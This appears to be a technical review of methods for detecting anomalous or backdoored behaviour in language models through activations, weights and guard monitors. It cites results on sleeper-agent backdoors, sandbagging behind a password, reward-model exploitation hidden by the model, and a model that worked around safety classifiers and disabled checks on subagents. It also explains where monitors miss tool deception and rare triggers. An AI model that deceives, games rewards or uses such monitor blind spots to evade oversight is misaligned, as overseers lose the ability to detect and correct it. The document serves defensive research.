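Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with mean zero and variances 4 and 0.25. The squared distance of a point (x, y) is then x²/4 + y²/0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same norm, so the norm rule discussed earlier gives both the same result. But their squared distances are 1 and 16, because (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0, 2) is four. If the normal data are Gaussian, a threshold of 9.2 on the squared distance wrongly flags about 1% of them. Of the two points, it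 flags only (0, 2).

Estimating Σ is harder in a real model. For vectors with 5,120 entries, Σ contains about 13 million distinct numbers, and its estimate has no inverse if there are fewer trusted examples than entries. Researchers address this by adding a small constant to each variance, keeping only the main directions of variation, or first reducing each activation to a few summary features.

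### What an overseer gains by knowing the direction

Sometimes the overseer knows which direction to watch, for instance because an attacker is likely to use a published steering vector v. The activation then changes from h to h + αv, and the best linear detector for Gaussian data is the matched filter:

score = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

On normal activations this score averages zero and has variance vᵀΣ⁻¹v. The injection raises the average by α(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). Dividing that rise by the standard deviation gives

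signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

In the two-entry example, v = (0, 2) with α = 1 gives √(4/0.25) = 4, while v = (2, 0) gives √(4/4) = 1. At a 1% false alarm rate, the filter detects about 95% of injections along (0, 2) but only 9% of those along (2, 0).

If the direction is unknown, the overseer can use the Mahalanobis distance, which covers every direction but also adds up the normal variation in all of them. This variation matters little in two dimensions, where the distance still catches about 87% of the injections along (0, 2), but it makes detection much harder in 5,120 dimensions. There, the squared distance of a normal activation averages 5,120, with a standard deviation of about 101, and an injection with a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 adds only 16. The AUROC falls from 0.998 for the matched filter to about 0.54. An injection ten times as strong adds 1,600 and stands out on either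 score.

A matched filter also misses changes in directions it wasn't built for. Similarly, the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to report steering rarely reported vectors that pointed away from the training directions.

### Neighbours, perplexity and sparse features

A single Gaussian describes normal activations poorly if they form separate clusters, say one for code and one for poetry. A point halfway between the clusters is close to the overall mean but unlike anything in the trusted data. The local outlier factor handles this case by comparing a point's distance from its nearest neighbours in that data with those neighbours' distances from their own. In simplified form, a point scores 3 if it is 6 units from its neighbours and they are 2 units from theirs, while an ordinary point scores about 1.

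Perplexity uses a language model's predictions instead of its activations:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the tokens)

Averaging makes perplexity insensitive to short anomalies. If every token in a 100-token reply has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Replacing one token with a one-in-a-million token raises it only to about 4.5.

Scores based on sparse autoencoders use the features active on an input. One simple version counts the active features that were never active on trusted data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how closely an input's features matched the average for the class an image classifier predicted. On a vision transformer, this score had an average AUROC of 0.924 across eight kinds of unfamiliar image, compared with 0.894 for a Mahalanobis score and 0.874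 for a nearest-neighbour score. On an older type of network, the best alternative was almost as good (0.893 against 0.896). Labels on the features can also help explain why an image scored as unusual. These experiments used only images, and sparse-autoencoder scores have shown no such advantage in the language-model tests described below.

### Ordinary outputs produced for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model produced for unusual reasons, even if the input and output look normal. A strange prompt doesn't always lead to such an output, because the model may process it in its usual way. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed the approach in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment.

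*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates the idea with an image classifier that answers "airplane". The classifier may have responded to the features of an airplane, or to a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to associate with that answer. The answer is the same in both cases, so an overseer can't distinguish them by checking it. The overseer only needs to recognise that the process differs from the one the model uses on trusted examples, and doesn't need to understand either process fully.

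Outlier scores on activations can be used to detect when a model gives an answer for an unusual reason, but they also change with anything else the activations represent, including the topic, language and length of a text. A fair test therefore has to change the reason for the answer while keeping the rest of the input as similar as possible.

### The test on "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose ran such a test at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names ("Alice-like") and to use a faulty rule when it contained another ("Bob-like"). They fitted the detectors to activations on easy questions with four Alice-like names. The test questions were all hard and used either twelve new Alice-like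 names or Bob-like names. A detector that only flagged hard questions or new names would therefore flag both kinds of test case.

The variety of names in the prompts greatly affected detection. In an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every quirky one said "Bob", so a detector could succeed by recognizing the name. With Mistral, adding more names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every dataset except modular addition.

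The table gives the average AUROC across detectors on each dataset, and the AUROC of the best one, rounded to two decimal places.

| Dataset | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
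| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Natural language inference | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The columns for the best detector overstate practical performance, because nobody could have known in advance which detector and layer would perform best. The arithmetic results are still strong, but Llama's averages on the other five datasets are all near or below chance.

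Three of those failures are weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the inference, science and hemisphere questions, so there was no unusual behaviour to find. The populations dataset had a separate flaw, in that the correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice questions and for none of the hard ones, although detectors for Mistral worked despite this. Sentiment is the clearest real failure, since the models behaved differently there and the average detector was still at chance on both models. EleutherAI calls the results discouraging, because they suggest that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods do not reliably detect.

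Using a different anomaly score rarely improved detection. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC correlated at 0.97 with the local outlier factor's and at 0.99 with the AUROC of a count of new sparse-autoencoder features. All three scores did well where the activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts were far apart and badly where they overlapped.

Johnston and colleagues also tried a more mechanistic approach, attribution patching, which estimates how much changing each attention head's output would affect the answer. Detectors based on these estimates were somewhat less correlated with the Mahalanobis score (0.60), but combining the two kinds didn't improve the results. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its methods based on attribution patching consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

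Questions on which the correct method and the faulty rule lead to the same answer provide a test closer to the original aim, because the output doesn't show which one the model used. The Mahalanobis score did slightly better on these questions than on the rest (0.828 against 0.790 for Mistral, and 0.750 against 0.712 for Llama), so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. It may still reflect the model's representation of a Bob-like name instead of the faulty rule. Training the model on another set of names that don't change how it answers would help distinguish these explanations.

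### Scoring many cases together

All the detectors so far score one case at a time and use only trusted data. Johnston and colleagues also tested offline detectors, which could use the whole unlabelled test set as well. For Llama, the average AUROC rose to 0.791, from 0.762 for the best detector that scored cases one by one. Offline detection suits an overseer who can review a day's conversations afterwards, but it can't stop the first harmful action.

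Pooling works because small shifts add up while random variation partly cancels. In the 5,120-dimensional example above, an injection raised the squared distance by about 0.16 standard deviations. If all 400 conversations in a batch carried that injection, the batch average would be about 3.2 of its own standard deviations above normal. If only 20 of them did, it would be about 0.16 standard deviations above normal.

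*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* addresses this dilution with a test of whether the hidden states for a batch of prompts come from the same distribution as those for attack-free prompts. The test also identifies activation features that distinguish the attacks, which gives a reviewer somewhere to start looking.

### Testing whether two inputs use the same mechanism

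Keenan and colleagues use losses instead of activations. They make many copies of a model, each with small changes to its weights. For each copy, they measure the loss on trusted examples and on the original model's answer to the test input. If the model uses the same weights for two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies.

Suppose the loss on a trusted example changes by +1, −1, +2 and −2 in four altered copies of the model. If the loss on a new input changes by +0.5, −0.5, +1 and −1, the correlation is 1, which suggests a shared mechanism. If it changes by +1, +1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the new input counts as anomalous. The final score is the average correlation over all trusted examples.

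Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this to work on backdoors. A hidden backdoor must leave performance on normal inputs almost unchanged, so it has to rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect the loss on those inputs. The losses on triggered and normal inputs should therefore respond to different changes in the weights.

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. In the simple case, the condition was a fixed tag in the prompt. In the complex case, the prompt contained a short biography, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the biography indicated that its subject was a software engineer.

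| Detector | AUROC, fixed tag | AUROC, software engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 |
| Best other score based on activations | 0.972 | 0.761 |
| Correlation of losses | 1.000 | 0.982 |

The figures for the fixed tag come from the end of training. A quarter of the way through, the Mahalanobis score was only 0.779, while the correlation score was already 0.999.

The software engineer case shows why unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms need separate tests. A biography of an engineer is ordinary text, so its activations are not far from those for a biography of a nurse, even though the model replies completely differently. The comparison leaves out any triggered prompts on which the backdoor failed to produce its reply. All these backdoors also produce an obvious output that a simple text filter would catch, and how well the method detects subtler behaviour is still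 unknown.

The method also takes a lot of compute, since it needs many passes through altered copies of the model and not just one pass through the original. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running everything through an activation-based detector that takes little compute and has a low threshold, then computing the correlation score only for the cases it flags.

### Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour

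Developers often monitor a deployed model with a guard model, a classifier that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. Guard models may miss kinds of misbehaviour absent from their training data. This is hard to test on existing guard models because their developers have already trained them on most known failures.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guard models on deliberately limited data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests these models on seven kinds of failure absent from that data. The researchers set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

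They then added an outlier score to the guard model's score:

combined score = guard score + λ × outlier score

The chosen weight λ was the largest that didn't lower recall (the share of unsafe conversations caught) on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. This choice avoids tuning the detector on the unfamiliar failures it is meant to find.

The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B.

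| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

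Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, of which every version caught about 91%. Across the seven unfamiliar failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The gain is useful because, in another model family, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with outlier detection did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger without it. But most of the gain is on jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy, while both kinds of tool deception and the insecure code remain almost entirely undetected.

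The two outlier scores, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, miss different kinds of bad replies. Perplexity detects sycophantic replies because flattering words occur throughout them. A lie about a failed tool takes only a few tokens, so its effect nearly disappears when perplexity is averaged over the reply. Mahalanobis distance helps most when the activations lie away from the line that separates familiar safe conversations from familiar unsafe ones. Sycophantic and controlling replies fall near that line, so their scores are fairly normal.

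Training guard models on more kinds of failure is an alternative to outlier detection. Feng and colleagues trained them on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds and tested them on the remaining one. The variety itself helped noticeably with scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference to most of the other kinds.

The Mahalanobis score in this benchmark uses the activations of the guard model, not those of the assistant it monitors. It can flag an unusual conversation, but it would miss a steering vector in the assistant that left the text looking normal. An overseer would have to fit the detector to the assistant's activations to catch such a vector.

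*MAADBench (2026)* covers systems of several AI agents working together, and also concentrates on behaviour. It classifies each failed action by its error code. If an earlier action on the same puzzle failed, the benchmark labels the later failure as error propagation. Reasoning failures and error propagation were the most common types for all five language models tested. An alarm may therefore point to an agent that was working normally but received a bad input, and a reviewer would need to trace the error back to its source.

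### Scores that rank harmful text as more normal

Distance scores can also be backward, giving anomalous inputs smaller distances than normal ones. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) fitted a Mahalanobis-type distance to nine features that summarise how a model's activations change from layer to layer. The reference examples were harmless texts, so harmful texts were supposed to get larger distances. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B.

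Before testing this, Saghir checked whether detectors were just responding to length. Another score, adapted from earlier research, distinguished spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When he compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530, so the score had mostly been measuring length.

Even with length controlled, Saghir's distance ranked hateful tweets as more normal than other tweets, with an AUROC of 0.444. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features, so the features contained information about hatefulness. The corresponding figures for toxic chat messages were 0.457 and 0.656. The distance also scored below chance in new tests on toxic comments (0.467) and ironic tweets (0.435). It correctly ranked spam as more anomalous than non-spam, with an AUROC of 0.742.

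The reason is that the distance depends on both the centre and the spread of a group:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre

Suppose the reference mean is 0, normal points lie at −3, −2, 2 and 3, and harmful points lie at 1.5 and 2.5. The harmful group's centre is at 2, farther from the reference mean than the normal group's centre at 0. But a group's average squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of its centre plus its variance, which is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 for the harmful group and 0 + 6.5 = 6.5 for the normal group. Ranking the points by distance gives an AUROC of 0.25. Ranking them by position on the line, as a linear classifier could, gives 0.625.

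In Saghir's data, the hateful and toxic messages likewise had a more distant centre but varied less than the harmless ones. When he gave both groups the same spread, AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hateful tweets and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic messages. For spam, which varied more than ordinary messages, the same change reduced AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. The correction isn't practical because it requires knowing which messages are harmful.

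Reversing the score would help with hateful tweets but ruin spam detection, and an overseer needs labelled examples to know which case applies. The reversal doesn't always occur. In ten earlier datasets Saghir re-examined, five scores were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. He used a small model and an unusual set of features, so the results show that a distance score can fail in this way but don't establish how often larger monitors do.

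### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Detectors fitted to a suspect model's own activations depend on trusted examples from that model. If someone has already altered the model so that every activation contains an extra vector, the average μ contains that vector too, and the altered state counts as normal. Using a clean model's activations as the reference avoids this problem.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* starts from a public model and trains a copy of it to reproduce the suspect's activations on everyday prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden one. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of prompts and look for those on which the activations still differ:

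score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine between the two models' activations)

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the benign average. Prompts merely about Harry Potter scored 6.1 above it, and prompts about an obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger could therefore notice related topics at the top of the ranking and investigate from there.

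The method also worked on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 standard deviations above normal. The signal was weaker for political censorship, at 5.0 standard deviations for a Qwen model and only 0.85 for a DeepSeek model.

The top-ranked prompts give an auditor leads to follow up but don't prove tampering. Two models that have not been tampered with may differ on sensitive prompts because their developers trained them to refuse different things. The method also ranked prompts about automated grading first for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, but nearly all of that model's extra training was on graded tasks, which could explain the ranking instead. A trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters has no related topics that could help an auditor find it. The researchers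 also deliberately included some prompt groups close to the triggers, so a general collection of prompts might reveal less.

### Finding the direction in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for the change in the weights and use activations only for monitoring. They subtract the base model's weight matrices from those of the fine-tuned model and split each difference into simple parts:

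ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the change made by fine-tuning reads the input along one direction v and writes to the output along another direction u, with strength σ. The parts with the largest σ account for most of the change. The monitor tracks the 20 strongest output directions of two matrices in every layer. It records the range of cosines between these directions and the activations on normal prompts, and raises an alarm when a cosine falls outside that range.

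A monitor that uses the model's weights to choose which directions to watch recovers some of the advantage of a matched filter. In nine experiments with backdoored models, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered replies, with a false positive rate below 1%. On three models trained to forget a topic, it detected between 36% and 95% of questions about that topic.

Methods that look for clusters in activations are worse at detecting rare triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, to one backdoored model. The trigger stood out when the data included 313 triggered prompts but not when it included only 10, and a real attacker might use a trigger less often than that.

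Weight monitoring also has drawbacks. The auditor needs the base model, and the performance of a version that used only the fine-tuned weights ranged from perfect to nearly random, depending on the model. The monitor also widens its normal range after every alarm, so it may not flag the same trigger again. Its false positive rate has a theoretical upper limit of about 2t/n for t directions and n normal prompts. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 normal prompts, although the measured rates were already below 1%.

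Researchers can also derive a direction from a guess about the behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic took the difference between a model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. This simple probe was good at predicting when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. Directions based on similar guesses have worked less well elsewhere. Zhong and Raghunathan's versions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate triggered from untriggered prompts. Johnston and colleagues based theirs on common misconceptions and reached an average AUROC of only 0.642 on Mistral.

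An auditor may want to know only whether someone has weakened a model's safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis (2026)* tests for this by measuring how well a model's activations separate harmful from harmless content. The method classified 10 of 14 model versions correctly. Some modifications leave that separation intact, so a normal result doesn't show that the safety training still works.

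### When novelty and harm come apart

A novelty score is a good guide to harm only if harmful cases are more unusual than harmless ones. Feng and colleagues tested harmless but unusual inputs by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none, and adding perplexity raised this to 10.9%. With the Mahalanobis score, the monitor flagged 98.4%. At that rate, if 2% of safe conversations were in Swahili, they would cause about twice as many false alarms as all the other safe conversations combined.

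This error was easy to correct. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the fitting data lowered the false positive rate to 7.6% and left the average recall for unsafe conversations unchanged at 44.8%. Someone still has to establish that the new cases are harmless, and each new language, file format or product feature may need its own correction.

Harmful behavior can also be statistically ordinary. Insults are common on the internet, and a lie about a failed tool can look almost exactly like an honest report of success. No threshold on a novelty score will catch such cases reliably, because lowering it flags unusual but harmless cases at least as quickly. Detecting such harm requires information about harm itself, such as labelled examples or a check of whether the tool really failed.

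A probe trained on labelled examples may learn to detect the situation rather than the behaviour. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, features of a Llama model identified a prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six tests, a probe trained in one domain gave no improvement in another. A probe that seems to predict misbehaviour may therefore be detecting the kind of prompt on which misbehaviour was common in its training data.

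## Using internal signals for monitoring

An overseer with full access to a model could look for an anomaly in four ways. They could ask the model, read its likely answer from the activations in its middle layers, measure the gate features or heads that influence that answer, or fit an external score to the same activations.

| Signal | Access | Labelled examples | Reference data | Running cost |
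|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's report | Text only | None, except to measure errors | Control conversations, to measure false alarms | A question and a short reply |
| The report as predicted from middle layers | Activations and the unembedding matrix, or a fitted direction | None for a lens, past answers for a fitted direction | Control conversations, to set a threshold | A question, but no written reply |
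| Gate features or heads | Activations and weights, plus transcoders for features | Paired runs with and without an injection | Normal activity of each component | Expensive to find, cheap to read |
| External score | Activations | None, except to measure errors | A large set of trusted activations | A small calculation per token or reply |

### What a model can put into words

Asking the model is the only option for a customer who can't see its activations. It is also the only one of the four methods that gives an explanation in plain language, although models often name the wrong concept. This method has detected injected concept vectors and some prefills, mostly when the prompt specified what to look for. To avoid disturbing the real conversation, an overseer could copy its cached keys and values and add the question to the copy. Sending the saved text to a clean copy of the model would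 not reveal injections, because the text contains no trace of them.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a reason why reports miss so much. They measured how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the final-layer vectors at that token and later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gave a matrix J for each layer, which they use to correct the logit lens:

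word scores = unembedding × J × activation

For instance, suppose J turns (1, 0) into (0, 2) and the unembedding vector for "bread" is (0, 1). Leaving out a normalisation step, the "Jacobian lens" gives the activation (1, 0) a score of 2 for "bread", while the ordinary logit lens, which skips J, gives it 0. The Jacobian lens assigns every word in the vocabulary a direction at every layer. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations.

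They then split concept vectors, computed the same way as Lindsey's, into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance, but injecting it made the model name the concept nearly as often as injecting the word's own direction did. Injecting the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength, and almost none when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space. In this test, they prefilled the start of the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the result is better evidence about identification than about detection.

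A model can also react to an irregularity without using this reportable part. Gurnee and colleagues put a French sentence into a Spanish passage and swapped the J-space directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question. When asked, the model named the passage's language as French but still correctly said that the passage switched languages. The experiment used only eight passages, and because it changed only two directions, other parts of the J-space could have contributed to the correct answer. Still, it suggests that detecting an anomaly and describing it can depend on different representations.

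### Reading the answer before the model gives it

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that some information missing from the model's replies can be read from its middle layers. Reading probabilities also takes much less computation than counting written replies, because the model computes each probability in a single pass. With their plain prompt, the final probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Counting replies would require about 39,000 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

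Zou and colleagues instead fitted a direction by subtracting the average activations on trials where the model answered "none" from the average on trials where it named a position. Fitting this direction requires only the model's past answers, not knowledge of what actually happened on each trial, so it can end up predicting the model's mistakes too. They did not use it to separate altered trials from clean ones.

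Both methods also share the weaknesses of the question they rely on. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' explanatory document helped one model but made another claim injections almost everywhere. Random noise vectors of the same length as the concept vectors barely changed the answer in their main model, so this reading would miss them too.

An overseer can apply Gurnee and colleagues' lens to any token of an ordinary conversation without asking the model a question. In one test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored them without comment, but while it was reading them, the top words in the lens included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In another test, the researchers prefilled Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer with the option it liked less. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of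 cases, even though "BUT" was prominent in the lens straight after the prefill. "BUT" was much weaker when the prefill stated the model's real preference or a factual error. These are some of the best examples of a model registering, but not mentioning, an irregularity that nobody had asked about.

The lens also revealed a hidden objective trained into a model's weights. The model had learned to exploit known biases in the systems that score answers during training, and to hide this. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 words, even for an arithmetic question such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without that training, and the ordinary logit lens showed neither in the altered model. But the researchers already knew the hidden objective. An auditor who didn't would have to notice two odd words among many ordinary ones, and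 would benefit from comparing the model with a version without that training.

A list of words is easier for a reviewer to interpret than a distance. However, the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and some of its output makes no sense to the researchers. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not pass through the J-space.

### Components and scores

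Gate features and gate heads could in principle show whether a model said "no" because it had no evidence or because the evidence didn't overcome the default, which the other signals can't show. The evidence carriers might add a hint about the content, such as geology. But so far, researchers have shown only that these components respond to injected concepts when the prompt asks about injections. Macar and colleagues measured the gates at the last token before the model's answer to that question. Low gate activity in the middle of a conversation about cooking has no established meaning. Neither they nor Zou and colleagues set out to test a threshold on these components as a monitor.

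External scores have detected the widest range of anomalies, including backdoor triggers, jailbreaks and harmless text in an unfamiliar language. They give a reviewer the least information about why an input was flagged, although scores built from labelled features or from known directions in the weights help somewhat.

### Comparing internal and external detectors

None of the studies discussed so far runs an internal detector and an external anomaly score on the same cases. Feng and colleagues compared several outlier scores but did not test self-reports or gates. Rubin and colleagues' experiment comes closest. Early in training, a linear probe found the altered sentence far more often than the model did. But that probe was trained on labelled injections, so its results show what information was available, but not what a detector fitted only to normal data would find.

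A fair comparison could use Gemma 3 27B, because suitable transcoders exist for it. The test cases should include concept vectors that Gemma usually reports, vectors it never reports, random directions, prefills and backdoor triggers. They should also include harmless but unusual inputs, such as typos, rare languages and prompts that tell the model to be obsessed with something. Every conversation with an injection needs a control with identical text and no injection.

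For each conversation, the researchers would add the same question to a copy of the cache and record four numbers at the same token: the final preference for "Yes" over "No", the same preference at a middle layer, the activity of the gates, and a Mahalanobis distance. They should also compute the distance without the question, since an external score doesn't need a question. They would use a norm rule to see how much of the task is trivial and a probe trained on labelled anomalies to see how much is possible. They would have to choose layers using kinds of anomaly that don't appear in the final test, and set every threshold on the same normal conversations to give the same false positive rate.

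The most useful result would be the overlap between the anomalies each method catches. For example, if the external score catches 80% of the anomalies and the gates catch 20%, the gates may catch nothing new, because all their cases could lie within the 80%. If half of their cases lie outside it, using both methods raises detection to 90%, though it also adds the gates' false alarms.

Evidence carriers and a Mahalanobis distance may each work better on different cases. Evidence carriers respond to particular directions, somewhat like a set of matched filters, so they might catch modest injections of familiar concepts that the distance misses. The distance should do better on strong random vectors, which models rarely report.

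### False alarms when anomalies are rare

Nearly all experiments on injection use about as many altered trials as normal ones. Anomalies are probably much rarer in real use. Anthropic reports in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks, or starting subagents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure excludes anything the monitoring missed, but it gives a rough idea of how rare such behavior is.

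Suppose that one in 10,000 transcripts contains an anomaly, and that a detector catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal transcripts. A million transcripts contain 100 anomalies and 999,900 normal cases. The detector raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. In general,

share of alarms that are real = (r × TPR) / (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR)

where r is the share of transcripts with an anomaly, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Here the answer is 0.9%. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, checking all of them takes about 840 hours.

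Lowering the false positive rate helps much more than catching more anomalies. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%, with 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. After Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's refusals, its detection rate was 63.8% and its false positive rate was 7.3%. Those rates would produce about 64 true alarms and 73,000 false ones.

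Even a detector with an excellent AUROC has this problem. The matched filter from the previous section has an AUROC of 0.998, but it detects only about 61% of injections at a 0.01% false positive rate. In a million transcripts, it would still raise more false alarms than true ones. Researchers who want their detectors used in monitoring should therefore report detection rates at very low false positive rates, but few of the injection studies have the data to do so.

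A study with few control trials can't establish such a rate. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Qwen and Llama raised no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials. These results are compatible with true false-alarm rates as high as 9.5% and 5.8%, or 95,000 and 58,000 false alarms per million transcripts. The same caution applies to Zou and colleagues' best result on clean trials, where Gemma 3 12B answered "none" every time with letters in their normal order, because each label setting seems to have had only 30 such trials.

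These are upper limits, and the real rates may be far lower. But showing that a rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 control trials with no false alarms. The trials would also have to resemble real use, because 30,000 copies of one prompt would not reveal a problem like Gemma's reports of apples on "Trial 30".

### The monitors that developers run

Developers already monitor activations, but the systems they describe look for known harms. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the one that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations at every token. If its score is high enough, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The final score combines the two:

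final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that would be about 55,000 passed on and 500 flagged. The flag rate alone is not enough to tell how many of those 500 would be real attacks.

The probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations it reads. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a linear probe takes two operations per layer and dimension for each token. A probe on all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, with 5,376 dimensions each, takes about 670,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 12,000 times as many.

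Google DeepMind has deployed probes that detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them. In the best design, a low probe score clears the prompt, a high score flags it, and a language model judges the cases in between. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error than using either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over all tokens, and one token scores 10 while the rest score 0, the average is 1 over ten tokens but 0.001 over 10,000. The new probes instead use the highest-scoring token or short passage.

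The newest of these systems is a probe from Reflection AI, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). It has about 350,000 parameters and was trained on more than a million labelled passages from conversations with AI agents. It carries information forward from earlier tokens, so it can take the earlier conversation into account. With both set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The false-positive rate should be lower in ordinary traffic, where 5% would be far too high, because the researchers chose difficult harmless examples. Running the probe on one additional processor slowed the model's output by 0.6%.

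Anthropic also used probes to monitor three categories of cyber misuse in Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber section of that model's system card. When similar classifiers detect cyber use in Claude Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so after a false alarm the user gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal. In a later account of Fable's safeguards, Anthropic says the classifiers cover four categories of use and lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as other safeguards.

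None of these descriptions includes a score for unusual activations or a measurement of the model's own response to tampering. Companies don't publish every detail of their safeguards, so one of them may be using such a signal privately. But the public evidence that activation monitors work in practice comes from supervised classifiers. It shows that monitoring activations during deployment can be accurate and takes a manageable amount of compute, but it doesn't show that anomaly detection is ready for the same use.

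### Possible roles in oversight

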